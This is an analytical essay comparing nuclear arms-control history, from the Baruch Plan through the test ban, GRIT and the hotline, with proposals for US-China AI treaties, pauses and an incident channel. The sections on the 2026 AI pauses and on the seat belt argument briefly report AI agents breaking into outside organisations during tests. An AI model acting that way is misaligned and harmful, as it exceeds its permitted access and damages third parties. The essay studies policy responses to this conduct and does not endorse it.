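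American politics also limited what Baruch could offer. After Baruch pledged in writing that there would be "no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards", the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had just made senators more protective of atomic secrets. In July, Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world was unable to arm.

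Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The American nuclear monopoly and the Soviet bomb programme seem the most important. The veto took up much of the debate but probably mattered least, since the threat of war was the only real sanction against a great power, with or without a veto. A more modest proposal might also have failed in 1946, so the plan's failure is a poor guide to designing a better one and doesn't prove that asking for everything at once is hopeless.

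### The agency and the treaty that came later

Governments eventually created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, but it owns no bomb plants and cannot punish anyone. It promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that countries don't turn it to military use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its inspections are now extensive, and 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it.

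The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the IAEA much of its present role. Countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty dropped Baruch's hardest demand, that the strongest country give up its bombs. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

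That bargain was openly unequal. China had tested a bomb in 1964 and so qualified to keep its weapons, but it did not join the treaty until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

### An agency, a joint project and a halt

In 2023 several academics, companies and world leaders, including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, called for an "IAEA for AI". Critics replied that governments didn't agree on the danger and that software was too intangible to inspect. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, answers that testing new models would produce evidence about the danger, and that an agency could monitor data centres instead of software.

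Belfield's agency would set standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance and help other countries share the benefits. National testing institutes would first compare their methods, then summits would turn those methods into common standards, and data centre inspections would come last. A "Secure Chips Agreement", his version of the NPT, would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment because fewer companies are involved. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters restrict, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

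Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in a partnership between governments and companies. Like the Atomic Development Authority, this project would bring dangerous work into shared, secure facilities. But Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase, while the Authority was meant to include the Soviet Union from the beginning.

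The plan closest to Baruch's in ambition is a draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American non-profit has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and the group wants to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations that chips perform) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, together worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

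Limits on computing power would soon become less effective if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, which would need two years to train that model today, could then train an equally capable one in about a week, without anyone monitoring them. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea".

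They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Radical plans were taken seriously in 1946 partly because a world war had just ended and people knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that governments may have to decide how to handle a future technology before they have seen any such demonstration of its dangers.

### Who keeps the lead and who moves first

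Boudreaux and colleagues take the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. The allied project clearly fails this test, since it would pool the resources of the leading country and its allies while China remained outside it.

Belfield's agency is harder to judge. If China could qualify for certification, the agreement would offer it chips that American export controls now deny it, which would be a real concession. But the agency would grow out of a network of testing institutes in the United States and allied countries, and Beijing might reasonably doubt that they would certify China. An advantage of Belfield's plan is that the United States could start alone, by regulating its own companies. That looked more likely when he wrote in September 2024, before Trump revoked the executive order behind much of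 the American regulation in January 2025.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty. The treaty would stop the United States from extending its lead, but a Chinese negotiator might object that it could also stop China from catching up. American companies could keep using the models they already had, on a much larger stock of chips, while Chinese companies could no longer train anything to match them.

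The draft includes an illustrative timetable that avoids Baruch's opening demand. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Each would begin tracking chips and make limited declarations about them. In the next stage, they would open secure channels between officials, warn each other of major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, including the locations and capacity of data centres. They would negotiate the ban on large training runs and test ways of verifying it only after these steps. The full agreement would follow, then years of work on making superintelligence safe, and finally its development.

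Neither side has to disclose first under this timetable, but disclosure can still hurt one side more than the other. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include them, and Washington could use it to find the smugglers. For Beijing, this would be rather like the survey of Soviet uranium. The early stages also place no limit on what anyone builds, so the country with more computing power could keep pulling ahead during the talks, as the United States kept making bombs in 1946. Still, giving a warning before a large training run is a much smaller concession than halting, and the two governments could keep exchanging warnings even if they never agreed on the rest.

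### Third countries and released models

Scher and colleagues estimate that a US-China halt without global enforcement would last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. Their draft agreement therefore covers other countries too, though an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China would control all amendments. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would face export controls and sanctions, and members could use force as a last resort against any that tried to build superintelligence.

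The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues resembles the NPT in that two powers with a shared interest would keep everyone else out. But the NPT has survived the arrival of new nuclear states, and nine countries now have the bomb. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, their treaty could not survive a single failure. That explains why they want such harsh enforcement, which also makes it harder to persuade countries with no say in changing the rules to join. The treaty also doesn't solve Baruch's problem with punishment. If the United States or China broke the rules, the other would still have to choose between accepting the violation and risking war with a nuclear power.

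Belfield proposes putting pressure on outsiders by denying them chips. This would work only while frontier AI needs chips that they can't make or smuggle, and he concedes that big improvements in algorithms would weaken his case.

Openly released models are a problem for all these plans because no agency could recall them. Belfield's regulators could test a model and refuse permission to release it, but only if its developer was in a participating country. Scher and colleagues would leave today's models in use and rely on halting development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous just to run. Once such a model exists, they say, governments would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive.

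One step they think governments could take now is to agree on a US-Chinese standard for open models that might help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Neither government gains if a terrorist group can download such a model, and this shared interest is the nearest equivalent to the one behind the NPT. The standard would mainly burden Chinese companies, though, because they release more of their best models openly.

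## The 1963 test ban and proposals to slow AI development

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was the first major nuclear agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It restricted only where the two countries could test their weapons and left both arsenals intact. The talks took almost five years, and for nearly three of those years neither country tested, although no treaty required them to stop. People who want American and Chinese companies to slow AI development before their governments reach an agreement can cite this pause as a precedent.

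### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Hydrogen bomb tests in the 1950s spread radioactive fallout around the world, and an American test in 1954 poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public pressure for a ban grew, but governments doubted that they could detect violations. In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to study detection as a technical problem. Their Conference of Experts concluded that 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and about ten ships could detect explosions as small as five kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Some underground explosions would still look like earthquakes on the instruments, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites.

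President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began on 31 October. Britain made the same offer, and the Soviet Union stopped after two final tests in early November. The scientists' agreement soon broke down. Data from American underground tests that October suggested small explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought, and American physicists calculated that a country could muffle a blast by setting it off in a large cavity. Soviet officials suspected the United States of looking for excuses to demand more inspections.

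The moratorium survived this dispute, but relations between the two countries worsened. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and in August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. On 1 September the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests over about two months, including the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later and in the atmosphere the following April.

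A test series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. This broke no treaty, but it gave the Soviet Union a head start. In March 1962 President Kennedy told Americans that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

### Kennedy's speech and the Moscow treaty

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. The United States, which had once asked for 20, now asked for eight to ten, and then for seven. Khrushchev felt tricked, because he had understood from American negotiators that three would be enough.

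In *American University Commencement*, a speech given on 10 June, Kennedy (1963) asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced new talks in Moscow. He also declared that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. He argued that even the most hostile nations can be relied on to keep treaties that serve their own interests, without asking anyone to trust Soviet leaders.

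The offer was a moratorium without inspection after all, but it covered only tests that could be detected by their fallout. The United States also gave up little by making it, because it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and had no urgent need for another.

Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the two governments agreed to set up the hotline by the end of June. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days, and the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

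### The price of leaving underground tests out

Each side could detect tests in those three environments from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors and the argument over three or seven inspections no longer mattered. Khrushchev had regarded inspections as a cover for spying. Kennedy would have had difficulty getting a treaty with a low number of inspections through the Senate, which approved the narrower treaty by 80 votes to 19.

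Eisenhower had suggested an atmospheric test ban in 1959, and the United States and Britain had proposed a partial treaty in August 1962, which the Soviet Union rejected. Since the idea was not new, something other than the treaty's design must have changed by the following summer.

Kennedy had wanted a comprehensive ban, which he said would check the arms race "in one of its most dangerous areas". The partial treaty did much less. To win over generals and senators, he promised a vigorous programme of underground testing, and both superpowers tested more often after 1963 than before. Some critics thought the treaty made underground testing respectable. It also removed the fallout that had drawn street protests, and with it much of the pressure for a wider ban. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. A comprehensive treaty opened for signature only in 1996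 and has never entered into force.

France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty, and China went on to test in the atmosphere until 1980.

Even so, the treaty ended most of the fallout, and its parties have kept to the ban on atmospheric tests. A comprehensive treaty might have achieved far more, but the two governments had already negotiated for five years without agreeing on one.

### Osgood's rules

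Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, published his GRIT strategy in 1962. A state that follows it keeps enough weapons to deter an attack and makes a series of small concessions. It announces each one in advance, describes it as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to respond in kind. It then carries out the concession on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing, and in a form the rival can check. If the rival responds, the next step can be bigger. If the rival does nothing, the state continues with small steps for a while. If the rival tries to take advantage, the state resists firmly, then returns to the policy.

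Unlike tit-for-tat, GRIT gives one side in a race a way to stop first. In tit-for-tat, each side copies the other's last move, so two players who have started racing will keep racing.

The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* counts it as an advantage that a state could reverse such steps without major harm to its security. That makes the steps easier to take, but it also makes them weaker evidence of good intentions, since an exploitative state could take them at little risk too. Osgood would have to answer that many small steps, continued even when the rival does not respond, add up to a large sacrifice for an exploitative state.

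### What happened in 1963, according to Etzioni

In a 1967 article, "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the events of 1963 as a test of this theory. In his account, Khrushchev answered the speech within a week by announcing an end to the production of strategic bombers, which the Soviet Union was probably phasing out anyway. The Soviet Union stopped opposing UN observers in Yemen, and the United States stopped opposing full UN status for Hungary's delegation. An agreement not to put nuclear weapons in orbit and an American sale of wheat followed the treaty.

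Etzioni thought the Kennedy administration ended the experiment in the autumn because it was succeeding too well. Public hopes were running ahead of what the administration wanted, West Germany was complaining bitterly, and an election year was coming. The Belfer Center objects that he missed the parallel cuts that followed under President Johnson, when the two countries reduced their military budgets, their front-line troops in central Europe and their production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. According to Russia Matters, the two governments announced these cuts unilaterally, without negotiating them in detail.

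The order of events in Etzioni's "experiment" fits GRIT well, but nobody knows what Khrushchev would have done that summer if Kennedy had given an ordinary graduation speech.

### Laboratory games and event data

Psychology experiments can include the control group that the historical case lacks, but they are less realistic. In a typical study, a volunteer plays many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose moves the experimenter has programmed. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed this research in 1978 and found support for most of Osgood's rules. Announcing a cooperative move and then making it tended to draw more cooperation than making the move without announcing it.

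One experiment also gives some support to Osgood's insistence on firmness. An opponent retaliated against volunteers' penalties, at a level that varied from volunteer to volunteer, and then switched to honest promises of cooperation. Volunteers who had met equal retaliation cooperated more at first than those who had met some of the other levels. The difference soon faded, probably because the opponent was programmed never to strike back when a volunteer exploited its promises. However, an opponent that had never retaliated did about as well, so this is weak evidence that firmness has to come first. The volunteers were also playing only for points, while national leaders have to satisfy generals, allies and voters.

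Event data come closer to real diplomacy. Researchers score news reports of one government's actions toward another from very hostile to very friendly, and add up the scores to track the relationship over time. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and Freeman used three such collections to study the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1987. They used the patterns they found to simulate how the three countries would respond to different strategies. A version of GRIT in which the level of cooperation kept rising did best. Another version improved relations only while one side kept making concessions.

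Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, reported that the behavior of all three powers was a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. Routine matters for GRIT because a government that mostly does what it did last month will be slow to respond to a gesture. The links among the three countries were also asymmetrical, so evidence that the Soviet Union responded to the United States does not show that China would.

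Reciprocity can also prolong a conflict, since governments return hostility as well as friendship. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) studied 12 pairs of countries and found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict. Reciprocity didn't predict which pairs would become more cooperative over the long term. The paper concluded that cooperation needed either reciprocity or a response to American actions, but that neither was enough to produce it.

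The most direct statistical test of GRIT gave the least encouraging result. In *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff measured Soviet cooperation with the United States in each of the 504 months from 1948 to 1989. They marked the months in which Mikhail Gorbachev's government announced important unilateral arms control initiatives, and separately marked the whole period after he took power in March 1985. Soviet cooperation rose by about 35 points when he took over, on a scale where the worst crises reached several hundred points below zero. The initiatives had no detectable additional effect.

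This result is narrow because the test measured Soviet behaviour to see whether the initiatives marked a change in Soviet policy, while GRIT is mainly a theory about how the other side responds. Schneider and colleagues also admit that their data might miss tacit bargaining. They did find reciprocity. Each extra point of American cooperation in a month went with about a quarter of a point of Soviet cooperation in the same month, though same-month figures can't show who was responding to whom.

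The history of one of those initiatives is more damaging to GRIT. In the summer of 1985 Gorbachev suspended all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. He extended the suspension several times, to about a year and a half in total, but the Reagan administration kept testing. The political scientist Alexander George thought that this moratorium had too many conditions attached to count as proper GRIT, but Kennedy's halt was conditional too. The results more likely differed because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing. George Downs and David Rocke, whom Schneider and colleagues cite, list among their conditions for a big gesture to succeed that the rival must be unlikely to prefer a continued race to mutual restraint.

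### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from surface ships and attack submarines, and would destroy many of them. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev agreed to most of it eight days later and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty and with hardly any negotiation.

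These withdrawals are the best example of how much reciprocal steps can achieve. They are weaker evidence that such steps create trust, because the two governments had just signed a major treaty on long-range weapons and the Cold War was nearly over. Both had other reasons to act. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, Bush worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. Battlefield weapons in Germany had also lost their purpose after reunification.

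Without a treaty, neither side had the right to inspect, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised.

### Whether it takes a crisis

Domestic need and fear may also explain the 1963 treaty. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, public fear of fallout probably would not have produced it without two unusual circumstances, the shock of the Cuban missile crisis a few months earlier and Khrushchev's political desperation. He needed calmer relations abroad to cut the cost of the arms race and raise living standards at home. He was also quarrelling openly with China, whose delegates were in Moscow for talks that July.

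This explanation and GRIT involve different mechanisms. A gesture raises p, the probability that the rival will hold back, while a crisis can lower the p that a state needs before it will hold back too. In the example from Kydd's model, suppose a near-disaster convinces a government that racing is more dangerous than it had thought. The value of racing alone falls from 3 to 2 and the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, while mutual restraint stays at 4 and holding back alone at 0. The threshold then falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so a government that puts p at 0.6 would now hold back without having learned anything new about its rival.

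Both mechanisms could have operated in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis may have made Kennedy and Khrushchev willing to settle, and Khrushchev may have learned from the speech that Kennedy was willing. That would also explain why Moscow accepted in 1963 a design it had turned down before the crisis.

A crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing began without one, and the Berlin crisis of 1961 helped to end it. The Cuban missile crisis may have been different because it made both leaders fear the same danger at the same time.

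### The AI pauses of 2026

Two leading American companies paused some of their work in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI announced in August that it had suspended part of the work of training its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards.

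Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more deliberate approach in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. This looks much like GRIT between companies, since Anthropic publicly announced a limited step and a rival reciprocated. But this step provides outside scrutiny and doesn't slow anyone down.

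Neither government has adopted proposals to slow AI development. VOA reported that Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI in his Shenzhen speech. China's five-year plan still aims for the lead in AI. Some American politicians disagree with Trump. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027.

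### What a company's pause tells a rival

Kennedy could stop American nuclear tests because the government ran them. When OpenAI pauses, Beijing learns little about what the White House intends, particularly while the president is speaking against restraint. American AI companies are not entirely separate from the government. Patell and Guest point out that it buys AI from them for military use, with contracts worth up to $200 million, and could become more closely involved with them. But if Beijing treats companies as part of the state, as Chinese military researchers did with DeepMind, it will also attribute to the state the work of every company that did not pause.

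The reason for a pause matters too. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped because they were worried about their own systems, but a company that wanted to win at any cost might have done the same to avoid a disaster that would delay it longer. A safety pause would therefore barely change p, though it might lower the threshold by showing Chinese officials that frontier models are dangerous to the people who build them. If so, a detailed account of what went wrong would be the most useful thing a company could share with a rival country.

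A pause in AI training is harder to verify than a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. Fallout from an atmospheric test drifts across borders, where any government with the right aircraft can sample it. A paused training run leaves no such trace, and a data centre can use the same chips to serve customers or train something else. OpenAI announced its August pause only after it had begun. Chinese officials had to take the company's word for it, and American officials would have the same problem with a Chinese pause.

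### What credible restraint would require

Patell and Guest examine promises about how a state would use powerful AI, and they don't address slowing its development. Their analysis still helps explain why short pauses offer little reassurance.

They distinguish costs that a state bears whatever it does later from costs that it bears only if it breaks its word. Let G be what an aggressive state would gain by using overwhelming AI power against a rival, and C the cost of its signal. If the state bears C immediately and can't recover it, attacking later still gains it G, because C is lost either way. A few weeks of missed training are a cost of this kind. An aggressive state might even be more willing than a peaceful one to accept this cost, since it has more to gain from keeping its rival calm until it is ready. If the state bears C only when it breaks its promise, attacking gains it G − C,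 so the promise is credible when C is larger than G.

Reputation alone is unlikely to be worth that much if G is world domination. Patell and Guest therefore consider deposits. The United States could house many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely, knowing that its hosts could seize or destroy them if it attacked. However, a country strong enough to overwhelm its rivals might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

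Another approach is to make misuse impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help attack another country. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. A rival would also need to know that nobody had retrained the model and that no secret model existed. Even a system that refused to help with an attack might still help build a successor without that restriction.

Patell and Guest's more practical suggestions are modest. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and could insist on being told about secret weapons derived from AI. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Each measure is weak alone, and new rules for AI weapons might alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons are close. Patell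 and Guest hope that several measures together would be enough to reassure a rival that is still unsure how much power AI can give.

The United States would be offering reassurance to avoid a war it doesn't want, which answers the complaint that reassurance is a favour to an adversary. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the ability to win.

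### Who gains from slowing down

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to use any agreed slowdown to catch up, so they conclude that the United States should develop AI as quickly as possible. Using other people's figures, they estimate that US control of key inputs such as advanced chips will erode with a half-life of five to ten years.

A unilateral American pause would help China, because Chinese developers could keep working while American ones stopped. How much it helped would depend on how long it lasted. If China is seven months behind, a complete two-week halt by every American developer would shrink that lead by less than a tenth, and the pauses in 2026 were much narrower than that. If ChinaTalk is right that about half of China's closeness to the frontier comes from following American work, a long pause might close the gap by less than a month for each month it lasted, because Chinese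 developers would have less to follow.

A mutual slowdown can favour whichever side is ahead. In 1963 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told senators that the test ban would prolong American superiority, because the United States had more experience of underground testing and the Soviet Union would find it slow and expensive to catch up. Opponents of the treaty, including the physicist Edward Teller, feared that it would preserve a Soviet lead in very large bombs. Both camps in this debate assumed that a freeze protects the leader. The same logic would give Beijing a reason to refuse a freeze now, and it contradicts the idea that any agreed slowdown must favour China. Dodge and Hochberg's case therefore depends more on their prediction that China would cheat undetected than on China being behind.

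The test ban also suggests that limiting one activity shifts effort to another. After the ban, weapons laboratories moved their tests underground. If the two governments limited only the largest AI training runs because those were easiest to detect, developers would probably put more work into smaller runs, better algorithms and getting more out of finished models.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, predicted to VOA that fatal mistakes with military AI would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He would prefer governments to work out beforehand how an AI error could start or widen a war, which he says nobody has yet done in enough detail. The incidents of 2026 were serious enough to stop work at two American companies, but they did not frighten both governments at once, as the Cuban missile crisis did, and Beijing could easily see them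 as American carelessness.

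## The hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the AI incident channel

In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, which did not limit any weapons. Over the next 25 years, they added an agreement on nuclear accidents, rules for warships that met at sea, and two offices for exchanging notices. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is also a confidence-building measure. Such measures help in a crisis only if each government chooses to use them when relations are bad.

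### A line between the capitals

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled giving his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. By the end of the crisis, Khrushchev was having his letters read on Radio Moscow to save time.

The hotline was a pair of teleprinter links, not a red telephone. Each side typed in its own language and the other translated, which gave leaders a written text and some time to think. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. The hotline's American end was in the Pentagon. Operators sent test messages every hour. Satellite links took over in the 1970s.

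Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson sent planes from an aircraft carrier, and Soviet commanders could have taken them for an American intervention in the war. Within four hours of the attack, Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going only to investigate. He also asked Kosygin to inform the other parties, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. Johnson was able to explain what his own planes were doing even though he still knew very little about the attack.

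Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, and Carter publicly called this false. A fast line can correct a misunderstanding, as it did in the *Liberty* case, but the hotline did not help when Carter thought Brezhnev was lying.

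### Notices about accidents

In the Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off one of its nuclear weapons and create a risk of war. The weapon's owner also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side would report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, and would announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

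The list had gaps. In November 1979, a training program running on an American warning computer made it look as if Soviet missiles were coming. Moscow appears to have learned of this from the press, and Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain. The agreement may not have covered the case, since the system had detected no object.

Two Soviet accidents in 1986 suggest that a promise to report makes some difference. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April, no treaty required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours, and its government kept silent for two days, until Swedish monitors had picked up the fallout. In October, an explosion damaged a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the Atlantic, and Gorbachev informed President Reagan within about a day. But Chernobyl had badly embarrassed Gorbachev, so the 1971 agreement to report such accidents doesn't fully explain why he informed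 Reagan so quickly.

In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Each government staffed an office in its own capital, and a satellite link connected the two. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who promoted the idea, had imagined officers from both countries working side by side. Leaders kept the hotline for emergencies while the centres handled routine business, mostly notices of missile tests and the declarations that arms treaties required. Under New START, the centres exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year.

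Washington and Moscow extended the use of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to cyber incidents in 2013. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the link between the centres to warn Russia against interfering in the American presidential election. According to press accounts, the reply was noncommittal. This exchange is probably the closest precedent for an AI channel, because it concerned software and the two sides disagreed about who was responsible. The message arrived promptly, but Russia continued to deny involvement.

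### Rules for warships

American and Soviet warships followed each other closely in the 1960s, and their crews often tried to intimidate each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships on successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea near an American aircraft carrier after flying past it at low altitude.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 prohibits ships from aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships as if to attack, or shining searchlights at their bridges. Ships also may not manoeuvre through the other side's formations in a way that hinders them. Pilots may not simulate attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop objects near them. A ship watching another must stay far enough away not to endanger it, but the agreement sets no minimum distance. The two navies also adopted a short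 code of special signals so that a captain could announce a manoeuvre to a crew that did not speak his language.

The two navies sent each other complaints through naval attachés. Every year, delegations led by admirals met, usually without publicity, to review the previous year's incidents. The participants were sailors who shared a professional interest in avoiding collisions, and they could admit a mistake without giving the other government a propaganda victory.

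Published estimates, mostly from American sources, put serious incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the 12 months to June 1983. The agreement may not have caused all of this decline. The two governments signed it at the same summit as their first missile limits, when relations were already improving. But by 1983 relations were very bad again, and if goodwill had been the main cause, incidents should have returned to their old level. The Soviet navy had also grown and was sailing further from home, which gave ships more opportunities to collide. But it had more large ships to lose and more experienced officers, so it might have become more careful even without an agreement. The rules probably caused much of the decline, but two annual totals are not enough to measure how much.

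The agreement also didn't prevent clashes that a government wanted. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and that the United States insisted it had a right to cross.

### The weaker record with China

The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provided for regular meetings, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement with the Soviet Union had, but did not include that agreement's rules or signals.

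On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing there. Each government blamed the other's pilot. American diplomats in Beijing struggled for hours to reach anyone in the government who would talk to them. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the plane's landing without permission.

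In 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea, and a year later they extended them to encounters in the air. The Pentagon nevertheless counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years from autumn 2021, more than in the previous decade.

Beijing has also withheld communication during disputes. It cancelled several military talks, including maritime talks, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China's defense ministry declined, and said a few days later that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Military talks resumed only after the two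 presidents met that November.

### The seat belt argument

Chinese officials are reluctant partly on principle. They regard American surveillance flights near their coast as the cause of the danger, and they suspect that safety rules would make the flights easier to continue. American analysts often report that Chinese officials compare the rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt.

As a prediction about accidents, the argument holds only if the rules lead to many more missions. If rules cut the chance of an accident in each encounter by 60%, the United States would have to fly more than 2.5 times as many missions before the total number of accidents rose. But China also wants fewer flights, even safe ones, and the risk of a collision is one reason Washington might cut them. A rule that removes this risk would reduce China's leverage.

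In 1972, by contrast, Soviet ships were shadowing American fleets in distant waters, so the rules protected both sides' surveillance. China had no comparable patrols off California in 2001. As the Chinese navy operates further from home, Beijing may come to want protection for its own patrols.

The seat belt argument also applies to AI. The AI agents known to have carried out break-ins during tests in 2026 came from American developers. Chinese officials could see an incident channel as a way for American companies to keep taking risks and have their government apologise afterwards. The Accidents Measures Agreement offers a partial answer, because it required the owner of a weapon to deal with the danger as well as report it. The brief statements the American and Chinese governments have published about their channel contain no such duty.

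### What the two governments have agreed

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, each government described the channel in one sentence. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) says the two countries agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is the same except that it says "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. The White House claimed that both countries had agreed to use this term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording".

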